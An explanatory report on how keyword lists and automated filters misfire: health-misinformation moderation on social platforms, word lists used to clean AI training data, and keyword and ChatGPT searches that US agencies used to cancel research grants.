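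Zannettou cites an experiment by Mena in which Facebook users were less willing to share posts with warnings. He also cites work by Pennycook and colleagues on the *implied truth effect*, in which people take the absence of a warning as a sign that a false post is credible. A keyword filter with poor recall makes this worse, because readers who have seen a label on nearly every vaccine post may trust an unlabeled post about burnt orange more.

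Figures from the platforms themselves are hard to interpret. On TikTok, videos without labels had a median of 24,800 likes and labelled ones 4,900, but this gap probably had more to do with the videos' subjects than with labels putting people off. Videos with the general COVID-19 label had a median of 194,000 likes, while those with the vaccine label had a median of 559.

Removal is a stronger measure than a label, but the evidence for it is also mixed. Meta had removed 20 million posts and other items of COVID-19 and vaccine misinformation by October 2021, according to techyes. CIDRAP's *Facebook's policy on anti-COVID vaccine content didn't stop users from finding it* describes a study of Facebook pages before and after the company announced its vaccine policy. Several subjects that seemed to break the rules made up a larger share of posts after the announcement. The odds that a post alleged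 severe side effects rose by 41 per cent, and the odds that it focused on children by 34 per cent.

These increases don't prove that removal was useless, because they might have been larger without it. Vaccination began at about the same time as Facebook's policy and gave people more to say about side effects.

A count of 20 million removals also does not measure how many of them were correct. In June 2021 the attorney general of Washington, DC, subpoenaed Meta for information about how it enforced its vaccine rules. The company answered some of the requests but refused to provide information on accounts that might have broken the rules or any action against them, according to the DC Office of the Attorney General (2024).

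### Errors by people

Some well-known disputes over medical information did not involve keywords. In November 2021 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published a whistleblower's allegations of poor practice at a company that ran part of Pfizer's vaccine trial. Lead Stories, a fact-checking company that worked for Facebook, judged that the article lacked context, and Facebook put a warning on posts that linked to it. The journal's editors protested in an open letter, but Lead Stories stood by its decision.

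People had read the *BMJ* article and disagreed about whether it would mislead readers, so a better word list would not have helped. The *BMJ* needed an appeal to someone who could overrule the fact-checker. On TikTok, a program that could recognize the WHO's account would have solved the problem.

Other cases combine both kinds of error. In February 2026 a woman posted a video on Instagram about the side effects of drugs she had taken for nausea in pregnancy, and mentioned that she had received fentanyl during labour. EFF submitted a comment on the case to the Oversight Board. According to the Board's summary, an automated system detected the post, several human reviewers examined it, and Meta removed it under a rule against admitting to the use of high-risk drugs. Another review upheld the removal on appeal. After the Board took up the case, Meta called its decision a mistake because its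 policy allows people to discuss prescription drugs they have taken.

The word "fentanyl" is the most likely trigger, but the reviewers could read the rest of the caption and still made the wrong decision. Human review does little good if reviewers associate a word with an offence in the same way the software does. Even the corrected decision barred Instagram from recommending the post and limited it to adults, so a pregnant 17-year-old could not see it.

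### Abortion pills, HIV, mpox and gender medicine

Meta restricts information on abortion medication mainly under its rules on drug sales. Like misinformation rules, these are hard to apply by keyword, because a drug's name appears in advice as well as in offers to sell it. After the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, *Meta is taking down posts about abortion pills on Facebook and Instagram* (Lodewick, 2022) reported removals under the company's community standards. Access Now (2022), a digital rights group, cited reports of restrictions on posts and hashtags containing "abortion pills" or "mifepristone".

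In a February 2024 letter, Meta told Amnesty International that it allowed guidance on obtaining medicines legally and unpaid posts educating people about medication abortion. Pinsof (2025) contrasts that letter with Meta's removal of Lauren Kahre's post on abortion pills.

There seems to be no study of HIV, mpox or gender medicine comparable to the one on TikTok, but each subject poses a different difficulty for a misinformation rule. During the 2022 outbreak, mpox mainly affected men who have sex with men. Health workers had to say so to reach the people at risk, but people who wanted to blame gay men repeated the same fact. A filter on "mpox" and "gay" would have caught this true statement whichever group made it.

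A rule that relies on official advice can lead a platform to remove true statements. In 2008, a Swiss expert commission stated that people with HIV did not pass it on through sex if treatment suppressed the virus and they met certain other conditions. Many specialists thought this premature, but later studies supported it, and the main US public health agency endorsed the message in 2017. A platform that removed whatever contradicted American health advice could have spent years removing this statement, which did much to reduce the stigma of HIV.

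Medical authorities disagree about gender medicine. In 2024 England's health service stopped prescribing puberty blockers routinely to children with gender dysphoria, while the American Academy of Pediatrics still supported access to them. A platform that deferred to the local medical authority could have treated the same sentence as sound advice in one country and misinformation in the other.

### The argument over removing false claims

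Morley, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *Public Health in the Information Age*, argue for stronger action against false health claims. They say that public health depends on the quality of online information and that education alone won't protect people. In one experiment they cite, messages meant to correct false beliefs about vaccines had no effect at best and sometimes strengthened those beliefs. They also argue that justice requires protecting the people most susceptible to bad information, and note that states and companies already block terrorist material.

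The comparison with terrorism is the weakest part of the argument. For terrorist content, companies share a database of digital fingerprints, each identifying a particular file that someone has already judged. But a false claim about vaccines can take any number of forms, and a doctor may quote it word for word to refute it.

Morley and colleagues take seriously the objections that such controls are paternalistic and restrict free speech. They quote the health researcher Gunther Eysenbach, who held that no single body should determine what is "correct" health information. The objection is strongest when the evidence is still changing. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that people had made the COVID-19 virus, treating an unsettled question as settled. It stopped in May, as American officials were reopening the question of whether the virus came from a laboratory.

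The same objection is much weaker for the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. A rule limited to specific claims with strong evidence against them would not affect most scientific disputes if the platform could enforce it claim by claim. If the platform enforces it by keyword, it may label content from scientists on both sides of a dispute and from those who only report data.

### What replaced the pandemic rules

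Twitter (now X) was the first of the three large platforms to stop enforcing its policy on misleading COVID-19 information, in November 2022, a few weeks after Elon Musk bought the company. It now relies mainly on Community Notes, which volunteers write and which appear under a post once contributors who usually disagree rate them helpful. Volunteers can respond to what a post claims rather than to its keywords, so a tweet about scuba diving is unlikely to be flagged by mistake, but a false post can spread before a note appears.

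YouTube gradually loosened its COVID-19 rules and had retired the last separate rules by December 2024, according to Deseret News (2025). First Amendment Watch reports that a broader medical misinformation policy now covers the disease. In September 2025, YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told a congressional committee that creators banned under the expired rules could return. It also alleged that the Biden administration had pressed it to remove pandemic videos that didn't break its rules, according to Engadget's *YouTube may reinstate channels banned for spreading covid and election misinformation*. If so, official pressure put those videos at risk, and better filtering would not have prevented that.

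The broader policy has not stopped people from advertising false cures. The Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita.es found more than 1,000 YouTube channels that used AI-generated doctors, including 20 that directly promised to cure cancer. It reported one video from each of the 20, and all were still online 72 hours later, according to a quotation in Penfrat (2026). YouTube could have acted on these reports without blocking any oncologists.

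Meta has reversed course most visibly. *Facebook bans major US anti-vaccine group* reports that in August 2022 the company banned Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group founded by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., for repeatedly breaking its misinformation rules. Two years later Mark Zuckerberg said that Biden officials had pressed the company to censor COVID-19 posts, including humour and satire, according to The Signal's *Google* (2025). In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checking programme with notes written by users, like those on X.

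By November 2026 Children's Health Defense was back on Facebook and Instagram with new accounts, according to a Guardian investigation cited in IBTimes UK's *Meta Quietly Restores Once-Banned Anti-Vaccine Group as US Loses Measles-Free Status* (2026). Kennedy was by then the US health secretary, in charge of the agencies whose advice platforms had used to decide which vaccine claims were false.

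## Word lists used to clean AI training data

The filters described so far block text that people are trying to read or publish. When developers filter a page on syphilis out of an AI model's training data, the page stays online, but the model learns nothing from it.

### From the web to C4

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. Many developers take much of that text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and then clean it, because raw web text is full of menus, spam and pornography. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is an unusually well-documented dataset of this kind. Google researchers built it from the archive's April 2019 snapshot and used it to train the language models T5 and Switch Transformer.

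Their program deleted lines that did not end in a punctuation mark or had fewer than three words, which removes most menus. It dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, and pages that a language detector rated less than 99 per cent likely to be English. It also dropped every page that contained even one entry from a list of offensive words.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, by Jesse Dodge and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, gives the size of the corpus in tokens (here, words and punctuation marks) with and without the word list.

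| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After every step except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After the word list as well | 365 million | 156 billion |

The word list removed 30 million pages, or 7.6 per cent. Those pages held 42 billion tokens, which was 21 per cent of the text. Dividing tokens by pages gives the average lengths:

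Removed pages: 42 billion ÷ 30 million = 1,400 tokens

Kept pages: 156 billion ÷ 365 million ≈ 430 tokens

The published totals are rounded, so the average length of removed pages could be anywhere from about 1,320 to 1,480, but it was clearly more than three times that of kept pages. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, which probably explains much of the gap. The totals do not show what the long pages were about, and both medical papers and erotic fiction tend to be long.

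### A list made for search suggestions

The list came from Shutterstock, a company that licenses stock photographs. Shutterstock uses it to filter autocomplete suggestions and recommendations, according to the notes to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*. The company chose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It calls the answer subjective and invites readers to add words.

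"Sex" is a sensible entry in a list of words to leave out of search suggestions. A customer who types "se" while looking for pictures of the seaside may not want it suggested, and a customer who needs pictures for a sex education leaflet can still type the whole word. In C4, the filter used the same entry to delete any page that contained the word.

The list also affected how T5 processes the word "sex". The model splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000, which its developers derived mostly from the cleaned English text. Because no page in that text contained "sex", the vocabulary has no single piece for the word, and T5 splits it into "s" and "ex". This does little harm by itself, since models split many uncommon words, but "sex" is a common word in unfiltered English.

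Other developers then copied the method. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, the multilingual successor to C4 also used a simple bad-word filter, with lists from the same collection.

### What the list removed

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the word list had removed and used a program to group them into 50 clusters by similarity of wording, giving more weight to words that were rare in the sample. Only 16 clusters, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, infant care, religion, gaming, law or politics.

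The remaining 69 per cent were not all wrongful blocks. Some clusters were hate speech, which the list was also meant to remove, and a mostly medical cluster can include advertisements for impotence pills. Enough medical pages were removed to form their own clusters, but the audit gives no page count for them, and nobody knows what share of all medical pages they were.

The researchers also tested whether the list removed pages about some groups of people more than others. They searched for 22 patterns, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "African American", and calculated the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) between a mention of each group and removal. PMI compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

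PMI = log₂ [ P(mention and removal) ÷ (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

P is the share of all pages. The fraction is the removal rate among pages that mention the group divided by the removal rate among all pages, which was 7.6 per cent. If the list removed 7.6 per cent of the pages that mention a group, the fraction would be 1 and the PMI 0. Removing 30.4 per cent, four times the overall rate, would give a PMI of 2, and removing 3.8 per cent, half the overall rate, would give −1.

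Words for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual" as well as "lesbian", "gay", "homosexual" and "bisexual", had the highest PMI, well above words for race and ethnicity. Pages that discuss anyone's orientation tend to use the word "sex", so the list could produce this result without containing any of these five words.

An accurate filter could also produce a high PMI if pages that mention lesbians are more often pornographic than other pages. The researchers therefore read a random sample of 50 removed pages. Of those that mentioned "lesbian", 22 per cent were neither offensive nor sexual, as were 36 per cent of those that mentioned "gay". Several of these harmless pages discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled removals were therefore correct by the standard of the list's users. With such a small sample, the true shares could easily be ten percentage points higher or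 lower.

### Whose English the list removed

Web pages seldom state the author's race, and the researchers thought guessing it would be impractical and ethically doubtful. They looked at dialect instead, using a model built from 60 million tweets with known locations and census figures on race. The model estimates the probability of each of four varieties of English for a page, and the researchers assigned the page to the most likely one.

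| Dialect assigned by the model | Pages removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The word list is not the main reason C4 contains so little African American English. Only 0.07 per cent of its pages, about 256,000, are in that category. If the list removed 42 per cent of such pages, there were about 440,000 beforehand, still only 0.11 per cent of the corpus.

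The removal rates also depend on how well the model identifies dialects. It was trained on tweets, which are short and informal, but the researchers applied it to web pages. It also classifies text by its words, so if swear words were more common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods, it could treat swearing on any page as evidence of African American English. The word list would then remove many of the same pages for the same words, and the 42 per cent would partly measure swearing. The gap between 42 and 6.2 per cent is too wide to dismiss for that reason alone, but it describes pages with a certain vocabulary, not the pages that Black Americans wrote.

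Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to clean web text, partly because hateful writing often contains no listed word. A developer could reply that web text is plentiful, and that losing some harmless pages is acceptable if it makes a model less likely to produce obscenities. This argument is reasonable for subjects that still have many pages after filtering, but weaker for a rare genital infection, because there may be few pages about it and most will contain a listed word.

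### Filters without a list of bad words

OSCAR, the multilingual collection, tags pages as "adult" using the addresses in the UT1 school blocklist instead of a word list. Its developers checked the first 100 French pages with this tag and judged 23 to be mistakes, most of them from sites that should not have been on the list. They suspect that pornographers once owned those addresses. Of 32,870 tagged pages, 1,063 came from tetu.com, a site for LGBT readers. OSCAR keeps tagged pages in the corpus, so anyone who trains a model on it can decide whether to use them.

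Developers also use quality filters, which are meant to remove badly written pages whatever their subject. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested six quality filters and four language detectors on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. One filter scored pages by their similarity to Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages eliminated 33 per cent of those by home inspectors, presumably because encyclopedias and novels rarely discuss problems such as damp. A quality filter can therefore block a topic by accident. But the study gives no reason to think that quality filters single out stigmatized subjects. Under one widely used set of rules, websites by counsellors and psychotherapists were among the least likely to be removed.

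Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, found a pattern more like the one in C4. They examined a filter for DataComp, a collection of captioned pictures for training image models. The filter scores how well each caption matches its picture and keeps the best-matching 30 per cent. Although it isn't designed to detect offensive material, captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed less often than captions that mentioned other groups. They used the same search terms as the C4 audit, so the two results are comparable. They caution that some of the gap could come from differences in how carefully websites caption their pictures.

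### Word lists and classifiers on the same text

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compared several filters on the same text. The study used five samples from Common Crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions of named people, and counted the sentences naming someone that each filter would remove. The table covers two word lists and three classifiers. "Postcolonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

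| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list (slurs) | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |

Each of the three classifiers removed less than 1 per cent of the sentences for every group, while the Shutterstock list removed several times as many. C4's developers used that list to remove whole pages, so it would have removed far more of their text than these percentages indicate.

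The Shutterstock list removed nearly twice as many sentences about Western women as about Western men. Some of this was intended. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose sentences the word lists and classifiers removed, but it was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text.

The classifiers' low removal rates do not prove that they make fewer mistakes, because Stranisci and Hardmeier did not check how many of the removed sentences were harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 36 per cent of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged, so at least one classifier must often have been wrong.

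A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and say which they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences that training-data filters had flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them, so the students might have kept a smaller share of a random sample of flagged text.

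This audit also found that the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8 per cent of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). The list seems to treat the two groups differently, but these percentages do not apply to all writing about them, because the comparison included only sentences that had already set off at least one of four filters. The list of slurs showed the opposite pattern, flagging 3.5 per cent of the sentences about transgender people and 5.7 per cent of those about cisgender people, because it contains no slurs aimed at transgender people.

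One of the 500 sentences described how doctors scrape off a little rough skin to examine a wart. Neither word list flagged it, but the FastText classifier did. One student would have kept it because people with warts need the information.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

A developer may also use a word list to keep a model from learning a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models that know little about making biological weapons. They focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Training such a model to refuse dangerous questions helps little because a user can undo that training, but a model that never learned the material is harder to misuse.

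One filter for AI training data works in two stages. Its developers had a language model extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on biology with both peaceful and military uses. A program searched the training data for these terms and passed any document containing at least two of them to a classifier, which was trained on examples labelled by experts and decided whether to remove the document. More than nine-tenths of the documents never reached the classifier, so it used less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model on the filtered data.

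For the main part of training, the researchers used the word list alone, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents. They compared the two methods in the final part, which uses a smaller selection with more scientific text. The word list alone removed 9.36 per cent of these documents, and the list and classifier together removed 4.96 per cent. The classifier therefore rated 47 per cent of the documents flagged by the list as harmless.

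The filtered models did no better than chance on some tests of the dangerous material. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on biology papers, over ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood. However, they could still use a document supplied with the question.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated ability when they tested common sense, reading comprehension, school and college biology, and a broad exam with 53 subjects. But they left out virology and medical genetics because both overlap with the material they wanted to remove. A model that had never learned how HIV enters a cell would have scored about as well. The exam included clinical knowledge and medicine, but ignorance of one disease would hardly change an average across 53 subjects. The researchers acknowledge that their filters removed a lot of text and that this may affect the models in ways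 that standard tests miss.

The gain from filtering may justify that loss for bioweapons, but it is less clear for offensive language. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. They suspect that filtering works well against precise facts found in only a few documents, and badly against general tendencies such as rudeness. If they are right, removing pages that contain rude words would do little to make a model polite but could still keep it from learning the medical facts on those pages.

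### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have measured whether word lists make models worse at answering questions about HIV, syphilis or other stigmatized diseases. The closest evidence is *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, in which Rathi and Radford (2026) deliberately removed medicine from training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions but did not get noticeably worse at other subjects. When asked common health questions, models trained with the most thorough filter gave correct answers about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model.

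A model can therefore lose its ability in a whole field while its other scores stay the same, so good general scores cannot rule out a loss on one disease. But Rathi and Radford used a classifier to find medical text of every kind, while a list of rude words removes only some of the pages on certain diseases, and the remaining pages may be enough for a model to learn about them. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

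The researchers also compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing only the words and phrases left the models with more knowledge of biology. C4's rule removed whole documents, so one sentence about impotence could exclude a long article on diabetes.

The Allen Institute has published the C4 corpus both with and without the pages its word list removed, so researchers could measure the list's effect directly. They would need to train the same model on each version and ask both about diseases whose pages the list often removed and, for comparison, about diabetes or asthma.

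Developers can also rewrite a page instead of deleting it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes using a language model to rephrase harmful pages and explain their dangers, so that the historical and scientific facts in them remain available. The rewriting model would have to be accurate enough on the subject to preserve those facts.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can audit C4 because its developers described every step and named the word list. Developers have since become less open. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found little about filtering in the recent ones. The report on Google's Gemma models mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" for removing harmful or low-quality text but does not specify them. The reports on GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several others do not mention filtering for harmful content.

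In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues listed several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, that had said they filter training data for harmful content. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the results. Developers have a good reason to keep a list of bioweapons terms private, and O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents they had filtered out. Developers do not have the same reason to withhold a list of sexual words or the share of pages on HIV that a filter removes.

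## Keyword and chatbot searches used to cancel research grants

In 2025, American agencies used word lists to decide which unfinished studies would lose their funding, whereas word lists that clean training data remove studies that have already been written up. Lawsuits later forced the agencies to describe their searches, so outsiders know more about these searches than about most commercial filters.

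### The Senate list

The most important keyword list came from Republican staff working for Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. In 2024 they searched the descriptions of more than 32,000 projects funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for about a quarter of federally supported science and engineering research at American colleges. Their program looked for 699 words and phrases linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and flagged 3,483 grants worth more than $2 billion. According to Carr and Manto's *In War Against DEI in Science, Researchers See Collateral Damage*, these were more than a tenth of all the grants NSF awarded between January 2021 and April 2024.

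Cruz said scientists should be working on cures for cancer, "not bean counting to satisfy the political agenda of Washington Democrats". His complaint had some basis, because since the 1990s NSF has judged proposals on their "broader impacts" as well as their scientific merit, and applicants can meet that requirement by bringing more women, minorities or disabled people into science. This was the main purpose of some of the flagged grants. The Colorado School of Mines, for example, received $1.2 million for a centre to train engineering students to promote equity among their peers, and a taxpayer could reasonably ask whether a science agency should pay for that.

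The staff tried to account for words with several meanings. They counted "Black" and "White" only when the words referred to groups of people, and they tried to exclude grants that used a word like "biases" in its technical sense. But they individually reviewed only the grants of more than $1 million. The average flagged grant was worth about $600,000, so probably no one read most of them.

When Cruz released the full list of grants in early 2025, ProPublica checked it with one of the models behind ChatGPT. The journalists told the model to read each description as an investigative reporter looking for Marxist propaganda, "woke ideology" or DEI, and to explain how the project fit any of those categories. They were most interested in the grants for which the model found no match. They then searched the researchers' own summaries of those grants and many others for words on the Senate's keyword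 list.

Several of the grants they found were medical. A grant for a device to treat severe bleeding had apparently matched "victims", as in gunshot victims, and "trauma". One for an eye-tracking system to diagnose concussion had apparently matched "traumatic", as in brain injury, and "status", meaning a patient's condition. A grant for an infectious disease sensor contained "POC", short for "point of care", and "barrier", the name of a part of the sensor. Outside medicine, a $470,000 grant to study how mint plants spread across continents contained "diversify", describing the plants, and "female", describing a young scientist on the team.

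ProPublica searched for mistakes, so its examples cannot show how common mistakes were. They do show that the staff's attempts to allow for double meanings failed with some ordinary medical words.

Other matches are harder to call mistakes. Vicky Yao of Rice University had a $610,000 grant to study DNA methylation, a process that can affect cancer and neurological diseases, and her application included outreach to community college students. Dominic Boyer, also at Rice, was studying how rain gardens could reduce flooding in Houston. The words that flagged his grant may have come from NSF's standard description of the funding programme, which the agency wrote during Donald Trump's first term. It also appears in more than two dozen other grants on the list. In both cases the flagged passage had the meaning the search was designed to detect, but it had little to do with the research. Applicants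 had often written such passages because NSF expected them to.

A University of Houston project examines why Black, Indigenous and other women of colour in the United States are nearly three times as likely as white women to die during pregnancy or in the following year. Nobody could describe the study without naming these groups, so a search for racial terms will always find it.

### What the agencies searched for

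Being on the Senate list did not by itself end a grant, and NSF did not at first appear to have acted on the list. In July 2026, however, NSF told a federal court that it had taken its search terms from the Senate report, according to Higher Ed Dive. NSF disclosed this in the lawsuit by University of California (UC) researchers that also produced the agencies' admissions about disfavoured viewpoints. To choose which research to stop, NSF had used a list that was too crude for a report to Congress, without a manual check of the smaller grants.

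NSF also used an internal search tool that generated terms related in meaning to the starting ones. The titles of the grants it cancelled suggest that many matches were not accidental. "Equity" appeared in 238 titles, "gender" in 58 and "underrepresented" in 50. "Community" appeared in 111, but some of those matches may have been accidental, because ecologists use the word for the species that live in one place.

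A second article in Higher Ed Dive describes the Defense Department's own list, which included "LGBTQ", "pay equity" and "neurodiversity", along with "climate change", "pollution control" and "air quality management". The last two are also topics in asthma research.

NIH used a shorter list of phrases, including "health equity", "sexual orientation" and "structural racism", a term for laws and institutions that disadvantage a racial group whether or not the people in them intend to. It also searched for variations on each phrase and looked specifically for grants to UC's ten campuses. Unlike NSF, NIH told the court in some cases which phrase had led it to cancel a grant.

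| Study | Phrase | Outcome reported |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and health among older gay men (San Francisco, $800,000) | "structural racism", in the title | Restored |
| Alzheimer's disease and dementia among Black women (San Francisco, nearly $200,000) | "structural racism" | Restored |
| Racism, mental health and substance abuse among young people who had been in contact with the legal system (San Francisco) | "structural racism" | None |
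| Gestational diabetes among Asian Americans (Los Angeles) | "health equality" | None |
| Recruiting and keeping minority students in science (Irvine, about $256,000) | "workforce diversity" | Restored |

The phrase "structural racism" alone led to the cancellation of grants on dementia, mental health and the health of gay men, so a tally of cancellations by search term would not show which patients had lost research. Gestational diabetes, which begins in pregnancy, is among the affected subjects because researchers studying why an illness affects one group more than another are likely to use a phrase such as "health equality".

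NSF, NIH, the Defense Department and the National Endowment for the Humanities told the court that they had chosen which grants to cancel by "general criteria" rather than assessing each one. They sent form letters and did not consider what individual researchers had already committed to their projects.

Matthew Spinelli, an infectious disease doctor in San Francisco, had a grant of about $4 million to study how consistently people take doxycycline, an antibiotic that can prevent some sexually transmitted infections if taken soon after sex. NIH cancelled it with a letter stating that research "based on gender identity" is often unscientific. *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Combined Motion for Summary Judgment* says the study had nothing to do with gender identity and measured whether men and women took the drug. Six participants were taking it when the grant was cancelled, which left no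 money to monitor their safety. Spinelli used his department's discretionary funds until NIH restored the grant in July 2025. This account comes from Spinelli's side, but anyone who compared the letter with the study would have noticed that the two are hard to reconcile.

Search phrases stopped far fewer studies than the total number of grants lost. Zinshtey reports that NIH suspended or cancelled more than 1,000 UC grants, nearly 700 of them at the Los Angeles campus. But the administration suspended hundreds of grants there over allegations about antisemitism and transgender athletes, regardless of the research topic. NIH cancelled dozens more because they came with a diversity supplement, extra money to support researchers from underrepresented backgrounds. A study of any disease could have one.

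### One question to ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds work in subjects such as history and literature, had most of its grants cancelled after a search that relied partly on a language model. In early 2025, NEH staff rated every award made since January 2021 as high, medium or low for promoting DEI or "gender ideology", or as not applicable. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office Trump had created to cut spending. McMahon (2026), the judge who later decided the case, found in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* that both were in their twenties and had no experience of government, grants or the humanities before joining the administration.

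Fox first searched grant descriptions for keywords including "gay", "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted the results under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". One of the "craziest" was for a book on activism over HIV and AIDS in American prisons. His keywords did not include "white" or "heterosexual", both of which the Senate staff had searched for.

Fox testified that he discarded this list. The *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) questions this, pointing out that he emailed the list to himself on the day he finished sending the termination notices.

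Fox next gave ChatGPT 1,162 descriptions of grants that NEH's staff had rated not applicable and asked about each one, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt asked for an answer of under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI. When a lawyer asked him how the model had understood the term, he said he didn't know.

The words "at all" in the question set a very low threshold. The High Point Museum in North Carolina had a $349,000 grant to replace its old heating and air-conditioning system and so help preserve its collections. ChatGPT answered yes because better preservation fitted "the goal of providing greater access to diverse audiences". Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*, counted 11 grants for such equipment among those ChatGPT assessed. It flagged only two, the High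 Point grant and one for a museum in Vermont, for which the stated reason was environmental sustainability. No applicant could have guessed from the question which two ChatGPT would flag. The High Point Museum eventually recovered about 70 per cent of its award.

ChatGPT also flagged a project to digitize flap books (books with paper layers that readers can lift) from a historical library of biology and medicine in Minnesota, explaining that the work promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". In other cases it seems to have answered the question roughly as Fox worded it. It flagged a biography because its subject was "a Black lawyer and jurist", and an anthology of fiction about the Holocaust because the writers were Jewish.

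McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have produced reasons because Fox's repeated requests implied that he wanted them. Language models do tend to go along with their users, but the question itself is enough to explain most of these answers. ChatGPT also left roughly 400 grants unflagged, more than one would expect if it had only been going along with Fox.

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings into a list of 1,057 DEI grants. He and Cavanaugh then reviewed the grants that nobody had flagged and ended nearly all of them too, treating awards from the Biden years as wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. A better model or a better question would therefore not have saved most of the grants. In all, they terminated 1,477 grants and kept about 40. By subtraction, 420 of the terminated grants, or 28 per cent, had no claimed connection to DEI.

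Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, had asked the two men to spare projects with no DEI component, but they refused. He didn't know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. When lawyers showed him some of them, he agreed under oath that they made no sense and that the one about flap books mischaracterized the grant.

ProPublica had used a model from the same company for a similar task, with an equally loaded prompt, but the journalists used its answers to decide which grants to read. Fox and Cavanaugh read only the short descriptions on their spreadsheet, not the applications, and copied the model's explanations into the official list of reasons.

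On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Her order bars the government from "giving any effect to" the terminations, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. In a passage quoted by SDNY Blog, McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." She held the government responsible for ChatGPT's answers because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. She also found that nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether the answers made sense. By this reasoning, an agency that relies on a word list would also be responsible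 for the results.

### Accidents and intended cuts

The infectious disease sensor ended up on the Senate list by accident. Cruz's staff did not object to diagnostic tests, and anyone who read the grant would have quickly cleared it. NIH did intend to cut the study of older gay men. It searched for "structural racism" because it wanted to stop funding research on the subject, and the study's title contained the phrase.

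Most of the health studies named in the UC disclosures were cut intentionally, so better software would not have saved them. Spinelli's study looks more like an accident, although his letter justified the cut on principle. NIH meant to end research on gender identity and, if his account is right, cut his antibiotic study by mistake.

The air-conditioning grant doesn't fit either description well. Nobody at DOGE objected to air conditioning, but the two men rejected McDonald's request to spare projects like it, and they were ending unflagged grants anyway. The test is whether the operator would restore a text once shown it, and they didn't correct the mistake when they had the chance.

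The agencies have not disclosed enough for anyone to work out what share of the cancellations were accidental. NSF and NEH gave the court lists of cancelled UC grants without the terms that had flagged each one. To estimate the share, someone would have to read a random sample of the cancelled grants and judge which ones expressed a view the agency meant to exclude. They would first need to know what that view was, and the executive order that told agencies to end DEI grants did not define DEI.

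### The government's reasons

The administration's basic argument is that voters elected a president with different priorities. The Department of Justice's *Defendants' Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a change of priorities as normal whenever a new president takes office. Federal rules allow an agency to end a grant that no longer serves its goals, to the extent the law permits, and agencies warn researchers of this in the terms of each award. The department argues that Congress, which set money aside for research grants in general, did not require any agency to keep paying for a particular one.

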